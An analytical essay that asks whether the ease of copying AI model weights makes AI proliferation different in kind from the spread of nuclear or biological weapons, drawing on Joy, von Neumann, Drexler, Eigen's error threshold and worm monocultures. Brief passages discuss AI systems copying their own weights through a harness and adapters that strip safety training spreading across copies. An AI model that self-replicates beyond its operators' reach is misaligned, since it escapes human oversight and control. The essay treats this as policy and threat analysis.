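# Does Digital Replicability Make AI Systems a Distinct Proliferation Risk?

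## The question and the argument in six premises

A thing is digitally replicable if anyone who holds it can make an exact copy of it by computer. A trained AI model is digitally replicable because it is a file of numbers, while a nuclear warhead is not. People who write about AI policy often compare the two. According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The article argues that the two technologies are more different than alike. Replicability may be the difference that matters. It may make the spread of dangerous AI a different kind of problem from the spread of weapons, or it may only lower the costs and shorten the time to react.

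Modern nuclear warheads are slow to produce. Each has a plutonium pit, a metal core that conventional explosives compress to start the nuclear explosion. The United States made pits in quantity at Rocky Flats in Colorado until the plant closed in 1989. The Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory then produced 31 pits for one type of warhead between 2007 and 2011. Current plans call for 30 a year at Los Alamos and 50 a year at a second plant in South Carolina, which is expected in September 2035 at a cost of over $22 billion, according to the association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount*. Other parts also limit production. For twenty years the country could not make the alloy for its warheads' radiation cases and relied on old stock, until a plant in Tennessee won approval to resume production, according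 to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). Each bomb also needs its own nuclear material, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measures in "significant quantities", roughly the amount from which someone might make one nuclear explosive: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

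The first copy of a leading AI model is expensive too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing one at hundreds of millions of dollars. The second copy costs as much as copying a large file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes this way of reproducing a model as cheap and exact.

### Holders, copies and running systems

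In arms control, proliferation means the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lacked them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, an article in the journal *Risk Analysis*, credits the non-proliferation regime with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Writers on AI use the word more broadly. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) applies it to a phase of the technology in which small, hidden, augmented, decentralised and openly released models evade controls designed for a few large, trackable computing clusters. *AI governance challenges part 3 proliferation*, from the Centre for Future Generations, concentrates on two routes, open release and theft. A definition that covers all these uses is the spread of a dangerous capability to more holders, where a holder may be a person, a group, a state or, if premise 4 below is true, an AI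 system that no one controls.

Holders and copies therefore need to be counted separately. A company that runs a million copies of its own model in its own data centres is still one holder, just as a state that doubles its arsenal is still one nuclear state.

The file that people copy contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets users send requests to the model. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but their developers usually don't release the training code and data. A weight file does nothing until someone runs the model. Running a trained model to get output is called inference, and it requires memory, processors and power for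 as long as it runs.

Even a running language model only turns text into more text. To search a disk or rent a server, it needs a harness, the ordinary software around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps. The AI company Anthropic uses "scaffold" as a synonym, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" for the program that repeatedly queries the model, carries out its tool requests and ends the run, and "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions. This distinction doesn't affect proliferation. A harness is also software, so a person who can copy a model's weights can generally copy or write a harness for it.

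### Copying by people and self-copying

"Replicable" can mean that something can be copied or that it can copy itself, and a thing can have the first property without the second. A song file can reach a hundred million computers, but a person, or a program that a person set up, makes every copy. Influenza, by contrast, copies itself. In an interview with Casey Walker, the computer scientist Bill Joy described how flu takes over part of the body to do this, and contrasted it with a factory whose workers build a bomb for someone else to set off.

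An open-weight model is at least like the song, but the ease of copying files does not settle whether any AI system is also like the flu. Hintze points out that a language model normally has no access to the file that holds its weights, so on its own it can't make a copy. If it had a harness with a command line and access to the disk where its weights are stored, it could copy the file and start a new instance. The ability belongs to the model, the harness and the surrounding machines together. This dependence on surroundings does not rule out self-copying, because the same standard would disqualify every living thing. As Hintze notes, a virus borrows its entire metabolism and copying machinery from its host, and nobody takes this to show that viruses do not replicate.

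Self-replication means that an AI system makes a running copy of itself without a person carrying out the steps. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) specifies that a complete copy includes the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, all working on other machines. Self-replication includes copying that an operator requested as well as copying that no one requested, though the two raise different concerns.

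A replicator's copies must also be able to copy themselves. If they can't, replication ends after one generation. Researchers have produced chains of self-copying systems in tests, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concludes that containing such a chain means disabling every copy.

### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument that replicability sets AI apart runs as follows.

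1. A danger that multiplies is of another kind than a danger that someone has to build unit by unit.
2. Exact copies of AI systems are cheap to make.
3. Nobody can confine or recall the copies that people have spread.
4. AI systems can spread without people.
5. No scarce input limits the number of running copies.
6. Defences do not keep pace.

Therefore the spread of dangerous AI differs in kind from the spread of weapons, and is not merely faster and cheaper.

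Premise 1 is the only one that is not about AI. It predates the current technology, and its best-known version is in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), which was about robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology. The argument needs this premise to get from "AI multiplies" to "AI is different in kind", so someone who rejects it can accept the other five without accepting the conclusion.

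Premise 2 is about files, whereas premise 5 is about inference. If a million people have the weights of a large model on disk but only a few thousand own the hardware to run it, premise 2 is true and premise 5 is false. The comparison with nuclear weapons bears directly on premise 5, because controlling them has depended on a scarce material. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, say that AI has no equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, and that the closest thing is computing power.

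Premise 3 covers only copies that have left their developer's hands, by release or by theft. A company can still switch off a model on its own servers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, explain that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the resulting risks cross borders. Bengio and colleagues accept that deleting a model from a hosting site puts a real obstacle in the way of casual users, but they claim that no one can get back *all* the copies, and a determined person needs only one.

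Premise 4 is about self-replication, and it is logically independent of premise 3. People might spread a model too widely to recall even if it could never copy itself, and a system that copies itself from machine to machine might still be easy to hunt down. So the argument has two routes to its conclusion, one through people (premises 2 and 3) and one through the systems themselves (premises 2 and 4). Refuting premise 4 blocks only the second route. Refuting premise 5 would weaken both, though how much depends on how many running copies it takes to cause the harm. A shortage of chips may do little to prevent an attack that needs only one running copy.

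Premise 6 is that, once attackers and defenders both have copies of a model, attackers gain more from them or gain it sooner. Defenders can still benefit from copying. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of open weights, since a defender can run an open-weight model on its own machines to look for vulnerabilities.

### Three readings of "different in kind"

The conclusion that AI proliferation differs in kind can still mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

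On the *property* reading, AI has some property that no weapon has. On the *growth* reading, the number of AI systems grows by a different law than the number of weapons. On the *control* reading, AI needs different controls than weapons do. The opposing view is that AI is only faster and cheaper to spread. On this view, AI has the properties of other dangerous technologies to a higher degree, its numbers grow by the same law with larger constants, and existing controls are enough if governments apply them more strictly.

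The growth reading is the one that allows a precise statement. If factories build a weapon unit by unit at a steady rate *b*, the number in existence after time *t* is

N(t) = N₀ + bt,

where N₀ is the number at the start. At the planned American rate of 80 pits a year, ten years yield 800 pits, and anyone who wants them twice as fast has to build more plant. For a replicator the new copies add to the means of production. If each copy produces on average R new ones before it is removed, and R stays constant, then after *g* generations

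N(g) = N₀ × Rᵍ.

R is the reproduction number. With R = 2, a single copy has 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation and over a million in the twentieth. With R = 0.5, a population of a thousand falls to about one after ten generations. A different growth law therefore does not guarantee a large population. A replicator with R below 1 dies out, while even a slow factory keeps adding to the stock.

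People can also produce this kind of growth. If everyone who receives a file passes it on to two others, the number of new copies doubles each round without any file copying itself. So the growth reading does not depend on premise 4, but it does depend heavily on premise 5, at least when counting running systems. These can multiply at a constant R only while there is capacity to run more of them.

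A technology can satisfy one reading and fail another. The 3D-printed gun, which the Centre for Future Generations mentions as an earlier case of danger from software, satisfies the property reading when compared with factory-made guns, because its design is a file that copies exactly. It fails the growth reading because each gun must still be printed individually, and a printed gun can't print more guns. The case also shows that exact copying alone is a weak form of the property claim, since a gun file is only a plan for a weapon, while a weight file is the working system once it is loaded onto adequate hardware.

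A contagious virus gives the opposite result, passing on growth and failing on property. It passes on growth because its numbers follow the replicator's law, rather than the law for bombs, as long as it finds new hosts. It fails on property because a state that deliberately releases such a virus is using a biological weapon, so some weapons already multiply themselves. This affects how to frame the comparison, since the claim that weapons don't copy themselves is true of nuclear weapons but not of all weapons.

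An airliner illustrates the control reading. Manufacturers build airliners one at a time, and their numbers grow as warhead numbers do, so they are not distinct on the growth reading. But governments do not control them as they control plutonium. Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Civil aviation relies on common standards for a technology that many countries are free to own. Horowitz and Kahn recommend bodies of this type as models for AI, including the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

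Their case also shows how someone can accept the control reading for reasons that have little to do with copying. They find three differences between AI and nuclear technology. The first two are that AI has uses almost everywhere and that its strategic value rises by degrees, whereas even one crude bomb changes a state's position. Both would hold even if models were hard to copy. Only the third, the lack of an input that governments can withhold, involves replicability. Here Horowitz and Kahn observe that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, while fissile material is finite. A defender of the six premises therefore has to show that copying creates the need for a separate form of control for AI.

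## Why self-copying technologies were first set apart from weapons

In April 2000, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Wired* magazine that self-copying technologies are more dangerous than bombs. Much of his work for 25 years had been on computer networks, but he was not worried about software. His argument is the fullest early case for premise 1, which distinguishes dangers that multiply from dangers that people build. It also includes much that premise 1 does not depend on.

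### Joy's argument

Joy begins with the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. Building a nuclear weapon required raw materials that hardly anyone could get and information that governments guarded closely. Biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale activity. Government laboratories did most of the work, and a small group had little chance of repeating it.

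He contrasts these with genetics, nanotechnology (building devices molecule by molecule) and robotics. He expected people to be able to misuse them with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials, and called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Anyone who has that knowledge can pass it on. Companies were developing all three technologies for sale, so governments could not easily keep the work inside national laboratories as they had with the atomic bomb.

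Joy calls self-replication an "amplifying factor" because one self-copying machine can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A laboratory that accidentally lets a single replicator escape may therefore do as much damage as someone who releases one on purpose.

Joy also argued that defences would not help. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had proposed protecting the biosphere with tiny machines that would act as a sort of immune system. Joy answered that such a system could attack the biosphere, as the body's defences attack the body in autoimmune disease. He thought shields against engineered organisms and robots would come too late or have side effects as bad as the threat. He concluded that the only option left was what he called relinquishment, in which people would agree to give up certain kinds of research.

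Joy combines two separate claims, one about access (how many people can start a disaster) and one about amplification (how far the disaster goes once started). A contagious virus that only a large state laboratory could make would amplify harm without being widely accessible, while a 3D-printed gun is accessible but doesn't amplify harm. Premise 1 needs only amplification. If knowledge alone turned out not to be enough to start a disaster, that would weaken Joy's forecast of murderous individuals but leave premise 1 intact.

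Joy did not count ordinary software among the dangerous replicators. He wrote that programs could copy themselves out of control on a network, but that at worst they disabled a machine or took down a network service. He considered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics different because their replicators would do damage in the physical world. By this standard, a self-copying AI system is dangerous only if it can also cause serious harm, for instance by helping or deceiving people, or by disrupting computers on which hospitals and power stations depend. Far more of the physical world relies on networks now than in 2000, so taking down a network is no longer obviously just a nuisance.

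### The description and the builder

Joy took his idea of runaway machines from Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), but the theory behind it goes back to the late 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Giving the machine a complete description of itself, the natural approach, leads to an endless regress, because the description becomes part of the machine and so has to include a description of itself, and so on.

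Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *From Idea to Reality*, explain how von Neumann escaped the regress. His machine has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, together with a tape that describes those three units. It reproduces as follows:

1. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
2. The building unit reads a tape as instructions and makes a new set of the three units.
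3. The control unit joins the spare tape to the new units and releases them.

The tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself, because the copying unit copies it without interpreting it. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, copying it for their descendants and reading it to make proteins. Offspring inherit random changes to the tape, so such machines could evolve, but with too many errors the line would die out.

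A trained AI model fits half of this scheme. Its weights are like the tape, since one program can copy them as data and another can load them and run the model. But von Neumann's machine also builds the new machine that will use the copied tape, while an AI system that sends its weights to a second computer depends on hardware that a factory has already made.

Von Neumann made things easy for his machine too, by assuming a plentiful supply of parts and leaving out fuel and repair. He remarked that living organisms are wildly improbable arrangements of matter, but that if one ever came into being, "from there on the rules of probability do not apply", at least in reasonable surroundings. This is what premise 1 gets right, since one unlucky event may be enough to produce a thousand replicators, while every bomb has to be manufactured. Most of the later dispute is about the condition that the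 surroundings be reasonable.

Drexler moved the idea to the scale of molecules. In a passage that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes, he estimated that a replicator would need less than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. Handling a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about a quarter of an hour. He also imagined artificial bacteria hardy enough to displace real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "grey goo" problem.

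### When doubling overtakes building

Drexler calculated that if only the first replicator builds copies, it makes 36 in ten hours. If every copy also builds, the population doubles every 1,000 seconds, and 36 doublings in the same ten hours produce about 68 billion replicators, the figure reported in the magazine Compute! (1987).

That is a contest between one builder and billions, so it flatters the replicators. A fairer test gives the other side a large factory. Suppose the factory makes *b* weapons in each period, while a single replicator doubles once in each period, and suppose for now that one weapon does as much harm as one replicator. After *t* periods the factory has made *bt* weapons and there are 2ᵗ replicators. The replicators fall behind early on and take the lead once

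2ᵗ > bt, or equivalently t > log₂ b + log₂ t.

| Weapons made per period | Period in which replicators take the lead | Weapons by then | Replicators by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 14,000 | 16,384 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 25,000,000 | 33,554,432 |

If each period is one year, the top row is the planned American output of plutonium pits, and a replicator that doubled annually would pass it in the tenth year. Increasing the factory's output a thousandfold, from the second row to the third, delays the crossing by only eleven periods. If we drop the assumption of equal harm and suppose each weapon does a thousand times as much damage as each replicator, the effect is the same as that increase in output, and the delay is again eleven periods.

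How long eleven periods last depends on the replicator. The 25 doublings in the bottom row take about seven hours at Drexler's speed and 25 years at one doubling a year, which would give governments a lot of time to act.

The replicators' lead may also be temporary, or they may never lead at all. If the factory makes 1,000 weapons per period and the surroundings support at most 20,000 replicators, the replicators pull ahead in period 14 and reach their limit in period 15. The factory catches up in period 20 and leads after that. If the surroundings support only 10,000, the replicators never lead. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a design with this kind of limit, whose replicators double into the trillions in little more than ten hours, but only in a special chemical bath that supplies what they need.

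### What might stop the doubling

Joy's critics mostly disputed the assumption that doubling would continue, rather than the arithmetic. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, compare his forecast with that of Thomas Malthus, the economist who expected population to outrun food. By Malthus's reckoning, there would be 256 times as many people by 2000 but only nine times as much food. These figures follow the same two growth laws, since eight doublings of one give 256 and eight equal additions to one give nine. Population actually grew only about sixfold, because people in industrial towns had smaller families, and food production kept pace because farmers raised their output.

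Brown and Duguid conclude that nothing replicates by itself. An Australasian seaweed, *taxifolia*, was spreading across the sea floor off France and California because conditions there suited it and it had no predators. The native seaweeds could not organise against it, but people have organised against disease with hand-washing, sanitary codes and the reporting of infections. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them. Computer networks spread viruses quickly, but they also spread the remedies quickly.

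*The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes a trade-off in designing self-reproducing machines. A machine can be simple if it leaves much of the work of reproduction to its surroundings, but it will then reproduce in few places. To reproduce in more places, it has to do more of the work itself, which makes it far more complex. This trade-off is reassuring about artificial machines, because those that can reproduce in many places will be hard to build. It is less reassuring about organisms that evolution has already made hardy, or about programs that run on much the same kind of computer wherever they spread.

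Brown and Duguid expected robots and software agents to remain harmless partly because computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language, learning and common sense of a five-year-old. Computers can now hold a conversation, so that part of their case is out of date. Their ecological point still stands, but it is narrower than it may look. They deny that replicators are likely to destroy humanity, and they accept that people may use them to do savage damage. Both claims are compatible with premise 1.

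Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, argued from a replicator that already existed, the computer virus. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) recalls that when computer viruses appeared, people feared they would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, an "immune system" of defences developed, and he put the damage at much less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He thought the fact that computer viruses are rarely deadly strengthened his case, because it makes more people willing to write them and everyone else more relaxed about stopping them. He expected a lethal replicator to meet a much stronger response.

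The answer is clever, but a stronger motive to defend does not make a defence arrive sooner. The table above shows how little even a great effort achieves when it comes late, against something that is still doubling. His damage figure is also a total over many outbreaks, whereas Joy feared a single one. Measured outbreaks of computer worms are a better test of whether defences can keep up than a comparison of total costs and benefits.

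Kurzweil favoured narrow bans over abandoning whole fields, which he argued would drive them underground and leave the expertise to the least responsible people. He supported, for example, a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, against physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. He also liked Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which a device has to fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server instead of carrying them, so cutting off the server stops replication. An open-weight model is nearly the opposite of this design, since every copy of the file contains everything needed to make the next one.

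Drexler came to think that the danger was avoidable. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Its message, Drexler (2004) writes in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, is that molecular manufacturing is simpler and more efficient with systems that do not replicate themselves. The title implies that manufacturing could still grow rapidly without free replicators. Machines fixed in a factory and fed with prepared materials could make parts for more factories, and none of the machines could survive outside. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), an announcement of the article, still acknowledges that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators. Others doubted that they were possible even in practice. *The End of the World*, a short reading list on such threats, cites 2001 articles in *Scientific American* by Richard Smalley and George Whitesides on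 why grey goo is unlikely.

Drexler's later view does not refute premise 1, because his view is about what engineers have reason to build. It also applies poorly to AI, because a nanotechnology factory can be useful without being easy to copy, whereas a trained model is a file and therefore easy to copy.

### Pathogens on both lists

Joy puts biology in both categories, with biological weapons among the old weapons and engineered organisms among the new replicators. A contagious virus used as a weapon is a physical thing that multiplies, so the line in premise 1 cannot be between the physical and the digital.

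The distinction also splits biological weapons into two groups. Anthrax bacteria multiply inside a victim but hardly ever pass from one person to another, so an attacker who wants to infect twice as many people needs roughly twice as much anthrax. By the test of premise 1, an anthrax bomb therefore belongs with the nuclear warhead. Smallpox belongs with Drexler's replicators because it spreads from person to person without the attacker's help.

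The influenza pandemic of 1977 probably shows what one release of a replicator can do. H1N1, a subtype of influenza A, had vanished from the human population in 1957, when another subtype displaced it. It reappeared in northeastern China in May 1977, reached the Soviet Union by November, and then spread around the world. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* (2024) reports that its genes were almost identical to those of strains isolated in 1950. *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* (2006) explains that twenty years of passing between people should have changed those genes a great deal. Influenza also has no known dormant phase, so the virus had most likely been stored in a freezer.

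How the virus got out is less clear. According to the 2024 article, the most likely origin is a laboratory accident or an escape from a trial of a live vaccine. Many of the viruses from the outbreak were sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (2026) treats as a sign of work on live, weakened vaccines. At a World Health Organization meeting in April 1976, experts had urged extreme caution over live H1N1 vaccines because several investigators were planning to develop and test them, according to *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006).

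*The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus* (2011) objects that a laboratory responsible for the leak would have disclosed it in the 34 years since. It adds that one gene segment closely resembles that of a 1947 strain, so the virus was a mixture, which could have formed naturally or artificially. The first objection is weak, because a laboratory that had caused the leak had good reason to keep quiet. The mixed genes are stronger evidence, but a laboratory strain could have them too. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024) still calls the frozen-sample theories unconfirmed, and a human-caused release seems best described as "probable".

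The illness was generally mild and struck mostly people under 25, who had had little or no exposure to H1N1 before it disappeared. Older people's immunity limited its spread, much as Brown and Duguid would expect. But the virus's descendants circulated until 2009, when a new pandemic strain replaced them, according to *Heterotypic Neuraminidase Antibodies Against Different A(H1N1) Strains are Elicited after Seasonal Influenza*. If the release theory is right, a single mistake led to 32 years of infection with no further human effort, which no accident with a single warhead could do.

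In 2005, laboratories in 18 countries mistakenly received samples of H2N2, an influenza subtype that had not circulated since 1968, in proficiency-testing kits. Health authorities advised the laboratories to destroy every sample. They could do this because the virus had not begun to spread, so they had to reach a known list of laboratories rather than a population of infected people.

### Why copying the recipe was not enough

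If contagious agents multiply without further effort by the attacker, it is surprising that states have used biological weapons so little. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *The Germy Paradox* (2019) finds no major use since the Second World War, despite extensive programmes, and offers three partial explanations: the skills required, a taboo, and the existence of nuclear weapons. The skills matter most here because they bear on Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough.

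Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past programmes, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a weapon. Success depended largely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and seldom write down. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development* reaches a similar conclusion about a former Soviet production plant in Kazakhstan, where success depended on more than money, recipes and equipment. According to a *Book review* of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, programmes tended to fail because their organisations neither kept this knowledge nor shared it well.

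The book *Barriers to Bioweapons* argues that the measures a covert programme takes to avoid detection also make it harder to produce knowledge. A scholars' roundtable published by ISSF adds that the Soviet programme suffered from rigid central planning, shortages and political interference, which led staff to concentrate on following correct procedure and even to fake results.

This history complicates the precedent on which Joy placed most hope. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally, according to Joy because they took enormous effort to create but would then be easy for others to duplicate. An AI model is also hard to create and easy to copy, and the American decision is some evidence for the control reading, since the government gave up a copyable weapon rather than merely keeping it from others. But the weapons were harder to duplicate than that reasoning implied.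 The Soviet Union also continued its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so relinquishment also needed the verification that Joy asked for and the convention lacked.

George Mason University (2024), summarising an interview with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that new technologies and AI do not overcome the barrier of missing know-how, because new tools demand new expertise of their own. That judgement applied to the tools of early 2024, and it would have to change if a model could coach a novice through failed experiments as an experienced colleague does. The barrier is lower still when the AI system exercises the dangerous skill itself. A model that can break into computers has that ability in its weights, so anyone who copies the file and can run it gets the ability too, without years of laboratory apprenticeship. Joy's claim about knowledge fits such a model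 better than it fitted the germs he was writing about.

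## What exact copying adds and what it costs

Someone who copies a model's weights gets its abilities only if the copying does no damage. Premise 2, that exact copies are cheap to make, is hard to dispute. Exact copying frees AI systems from a limit that holds back natural replicators, but it also removes the random variation that makes those replicators so hard to eradicate.

### How the thousandth copy stays identical

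A photocopy of a photocopy gets worse because the machine reproduces the smudges along with the text. Digital copying avoids this because a computer only has to tell two values apart. If the charge that represents a 1 has weakened a little, the circuit still reads it as a 1 and writes the copy at full strength.

A larger fault can turn a 1 into a 0. Storage devices protect against this with error-correcting codes, which add bits that the device uses to work out the right value. The simplest code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the vote goes wrong only when at least two of the three flip, which happens about three times in a trillion. Real devices use codes that give better protection in less space.

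The recipient can then check the file with a hash, a short number that a program computes from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit number from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and a damaged file has roughly one chance in 10⁷⁷ of matching the original's hash. If the two hashes differ, the recipient discards the file and copies it again.

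Suppose that one copy in a thousand introduces an error and that nobody checks. After a chain of a thousand copies, each made from the one before, there is a 63 per cent chance that the final file is damaged. If every recipient checks the file against the hash of the original, and copies it again if the check fails, errors can't build up, however long the chain is. The final file is then perfect, and the whole chain needs only about one extra copy.

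### Eigen's limit on natural replicators

Living things have no such reference to check against, and this limits how much they can inherit. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen described an error threshold, which *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* explains as a limit on the information a genome can store at a given mutation rate.

Take a sequence with *L* sites, and suppose that copying gets each site wrong with probability *u*. Suppose also that an intact sequence leaves *s* times as many copies as any mutant, and that mutants never change back. The chance of an error-free copy is (1 − u)ᴸ, which is close to e⁻ᵘᴸ when *u* is small. Intact sequences can hold their own against the mutants only if s × e⁻ᵘᴸ is greater than 1, which means that

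L < ln(s)/u.

An error rate of 1 per cent, which is optimistic for the earliest self-copying molecules, limits a sequence to about 100 units, according to *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*. That is enough to encode a protein of 33 amino acids. Longer sequences need more accurate copying machinery, but the instructions for that machinery need a longer sequence. *Hypercycle* describes this circular problem, known as Eigen's paradox. The paradox doesn't apply to AI systems, because people had built accurate copying machinery before there were any models to copy.

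*RNA Virus Fidelity Mutants* reports that most RNA viruses make about one error per 10,000 bases, and that many have genomes of about that length. With *u* at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a maximum genome length of about 6,900 bases if *s* is 2, and 23,000 if *s* is 10. For a virus with 10,000 bases, 37 per cent of new genomes contain no errors, so an intact genome must leave at least 2.7 times as many copies as a mutant for the virus to stay within the limit. *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold* also finds that doubling the length of the genome roughly halves the error rate that the virus can tolerate.

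The formula is a simplification. According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, whether the threshold exists, and where, depends on how mutations affect reproduction, and most studies consider only the simplest case. Crossing the threshold also doesn't necessarily kill the population. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, distinguish the error threshold, beyond which a population loses its best version, from an extinction threshold, beyond which lethal mutations destroy the whole population.

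A model with 6.75 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 13.5 gigabytes, or 108 billion bits. If a computer copied it as inaccurately as an RNA virus copies its genome, each copy would have about 11 million wrong bits. Animal and plant cells copy far more accurately. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, cite a rate of at most about one mutation per 10 billion base pairs. Even at that rate, each copy of the model would have about 11 errors, and by Eigen's formula the intact version would have to reproduce nearly 50,000 times as fast as damaged ones to persist.

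That overstates the difficulty, because most single-bit errors would barely affect a model's output, although a flip in the wrong place can multiply a weight by an enormous factor. A hash check screens out files with either kind of error before anyone runs them, whereas natural selection removes damaged genomes only after they fail to compete. The intact file therefore doesn't have to outcompete damaged copies, so Eigen's formula doesn't limit its length.

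Exact copying also rules out any equivalent of the antiviral drugs that work by raising a virus's mutation rate, provided the file's holders check it for errors. Bull and colleagues argue that these drugs work by causing enough lethal mutations to drive the virus population extinct.

### Why fidelity might make AI more dangerous

Every copy of a stolen AI model file works as well as the original on the developer's servers, even if it was made from another copy, whereas stolen germs are of limited use without the tacit knowledge of the people who worked with them.

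Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, explains that identical digital models can share what they learn directly, which people can't do. The connections that hold a person's knowledge suit only that person's brain, so people have to teach slowly, through words and examples, and the pupil has to practise. If a thousand copies of a model each study different material and then exchange the changes to their weights, every copy gains from what the others learned.

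This sharing depends on exact copying, since a list of changes to one model's weights is useful only for a model with the same weights. People already share changes to open-weight models this way, as small files called adapters. An adapter trained on one copy works on every identical copy, so if one person trains an adapter that removes a model's safety training, everyone else who has the model can apply it within minutes, without repeating the work.

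The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it takes decades to raise and train a skilled adult, whereas the owner of a skilled program can fill all the available hardware with copies that are just as skilled. He also suggested that a group of copies with a common goal, which he called a "copy clan", would avoid many of the disputes that make human organisations inefficient.

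Bostrom's claim about skill fits current models well if the copies run on adequate hardware. His claim about goals depends on the copies sharing a goal, which identical weights don't guarantee. Two copies of the same model can bargain against each other if their users give them opposing instructions. If a thousand groups have the same file, each group has its own aims, so their copies won't automatically work together.

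### Why identical copies might be easier to stop

An exact replicator gets none of the benefits of mutation. If influenza copied itself perfectly, for example, a vaccine that worked once would keep working. Most mutations harm a virus, but *RNA Virus Fidelity Mutants* suggests that the benefits of mutating so much may outweigh the risks, given how common RNA viruses are.

Whether copies can inherit differences matters most when people try to eradicate an AI system. Suppose a defence removes 999 of every 1,000 copies, leaving 1,000 out of a million. If the survivors are identical to the rest and were merely lucky, repeating the defence before they multiply leaves about one. If they survived because of a difference that their own copies will inherit, repeating it may remove none of them, and they can multiply into a population that the defence doesn't affect.

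The nanotechnologists who worried about runaway replicators wanted error-checked replication for this reason. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recommends against any replicator that can survive mutation or evolve, and argues that engineered replicators could be much safer than natural bacteria and viruses, which evolve rapidly. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* similarly predicts that US regulators would be unlikely to approve a medical nanodevice that could replicate, evolve or mutate inside a patient. By this standard, an AI model with a hash check is a well-designed replicator, though the guidelines also call for other safeguards, including dependence on a substance not found in nature.

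Identical copies also have identical flaws. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this point to Microsoft Windows in *CyberInsecurity*. Windows made up 94 per cent of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. They argued that worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread so fast because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, so a worm could infect almost any computer it reached. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach all of them. Geer and colleagues proposed using several kinds of system, so that a single flaw would not affect every computer.

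The industry analyst Michael Gartenberg disagreed, pointing out in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing* that 16 of the 29 security advisories the Computer Emergency Response Team had issued the previous year involved Linux or other open-source products, and that any popular system attracts attackers. That shows that other systems have flaws too, but not that they have the same flaws. Suppose a worm picks computers at random and has a reproduction number of 5 when every computer runs the same system. If five equally common systems share the market and the worm can attack only one of them, its reproduction number falls to 1.

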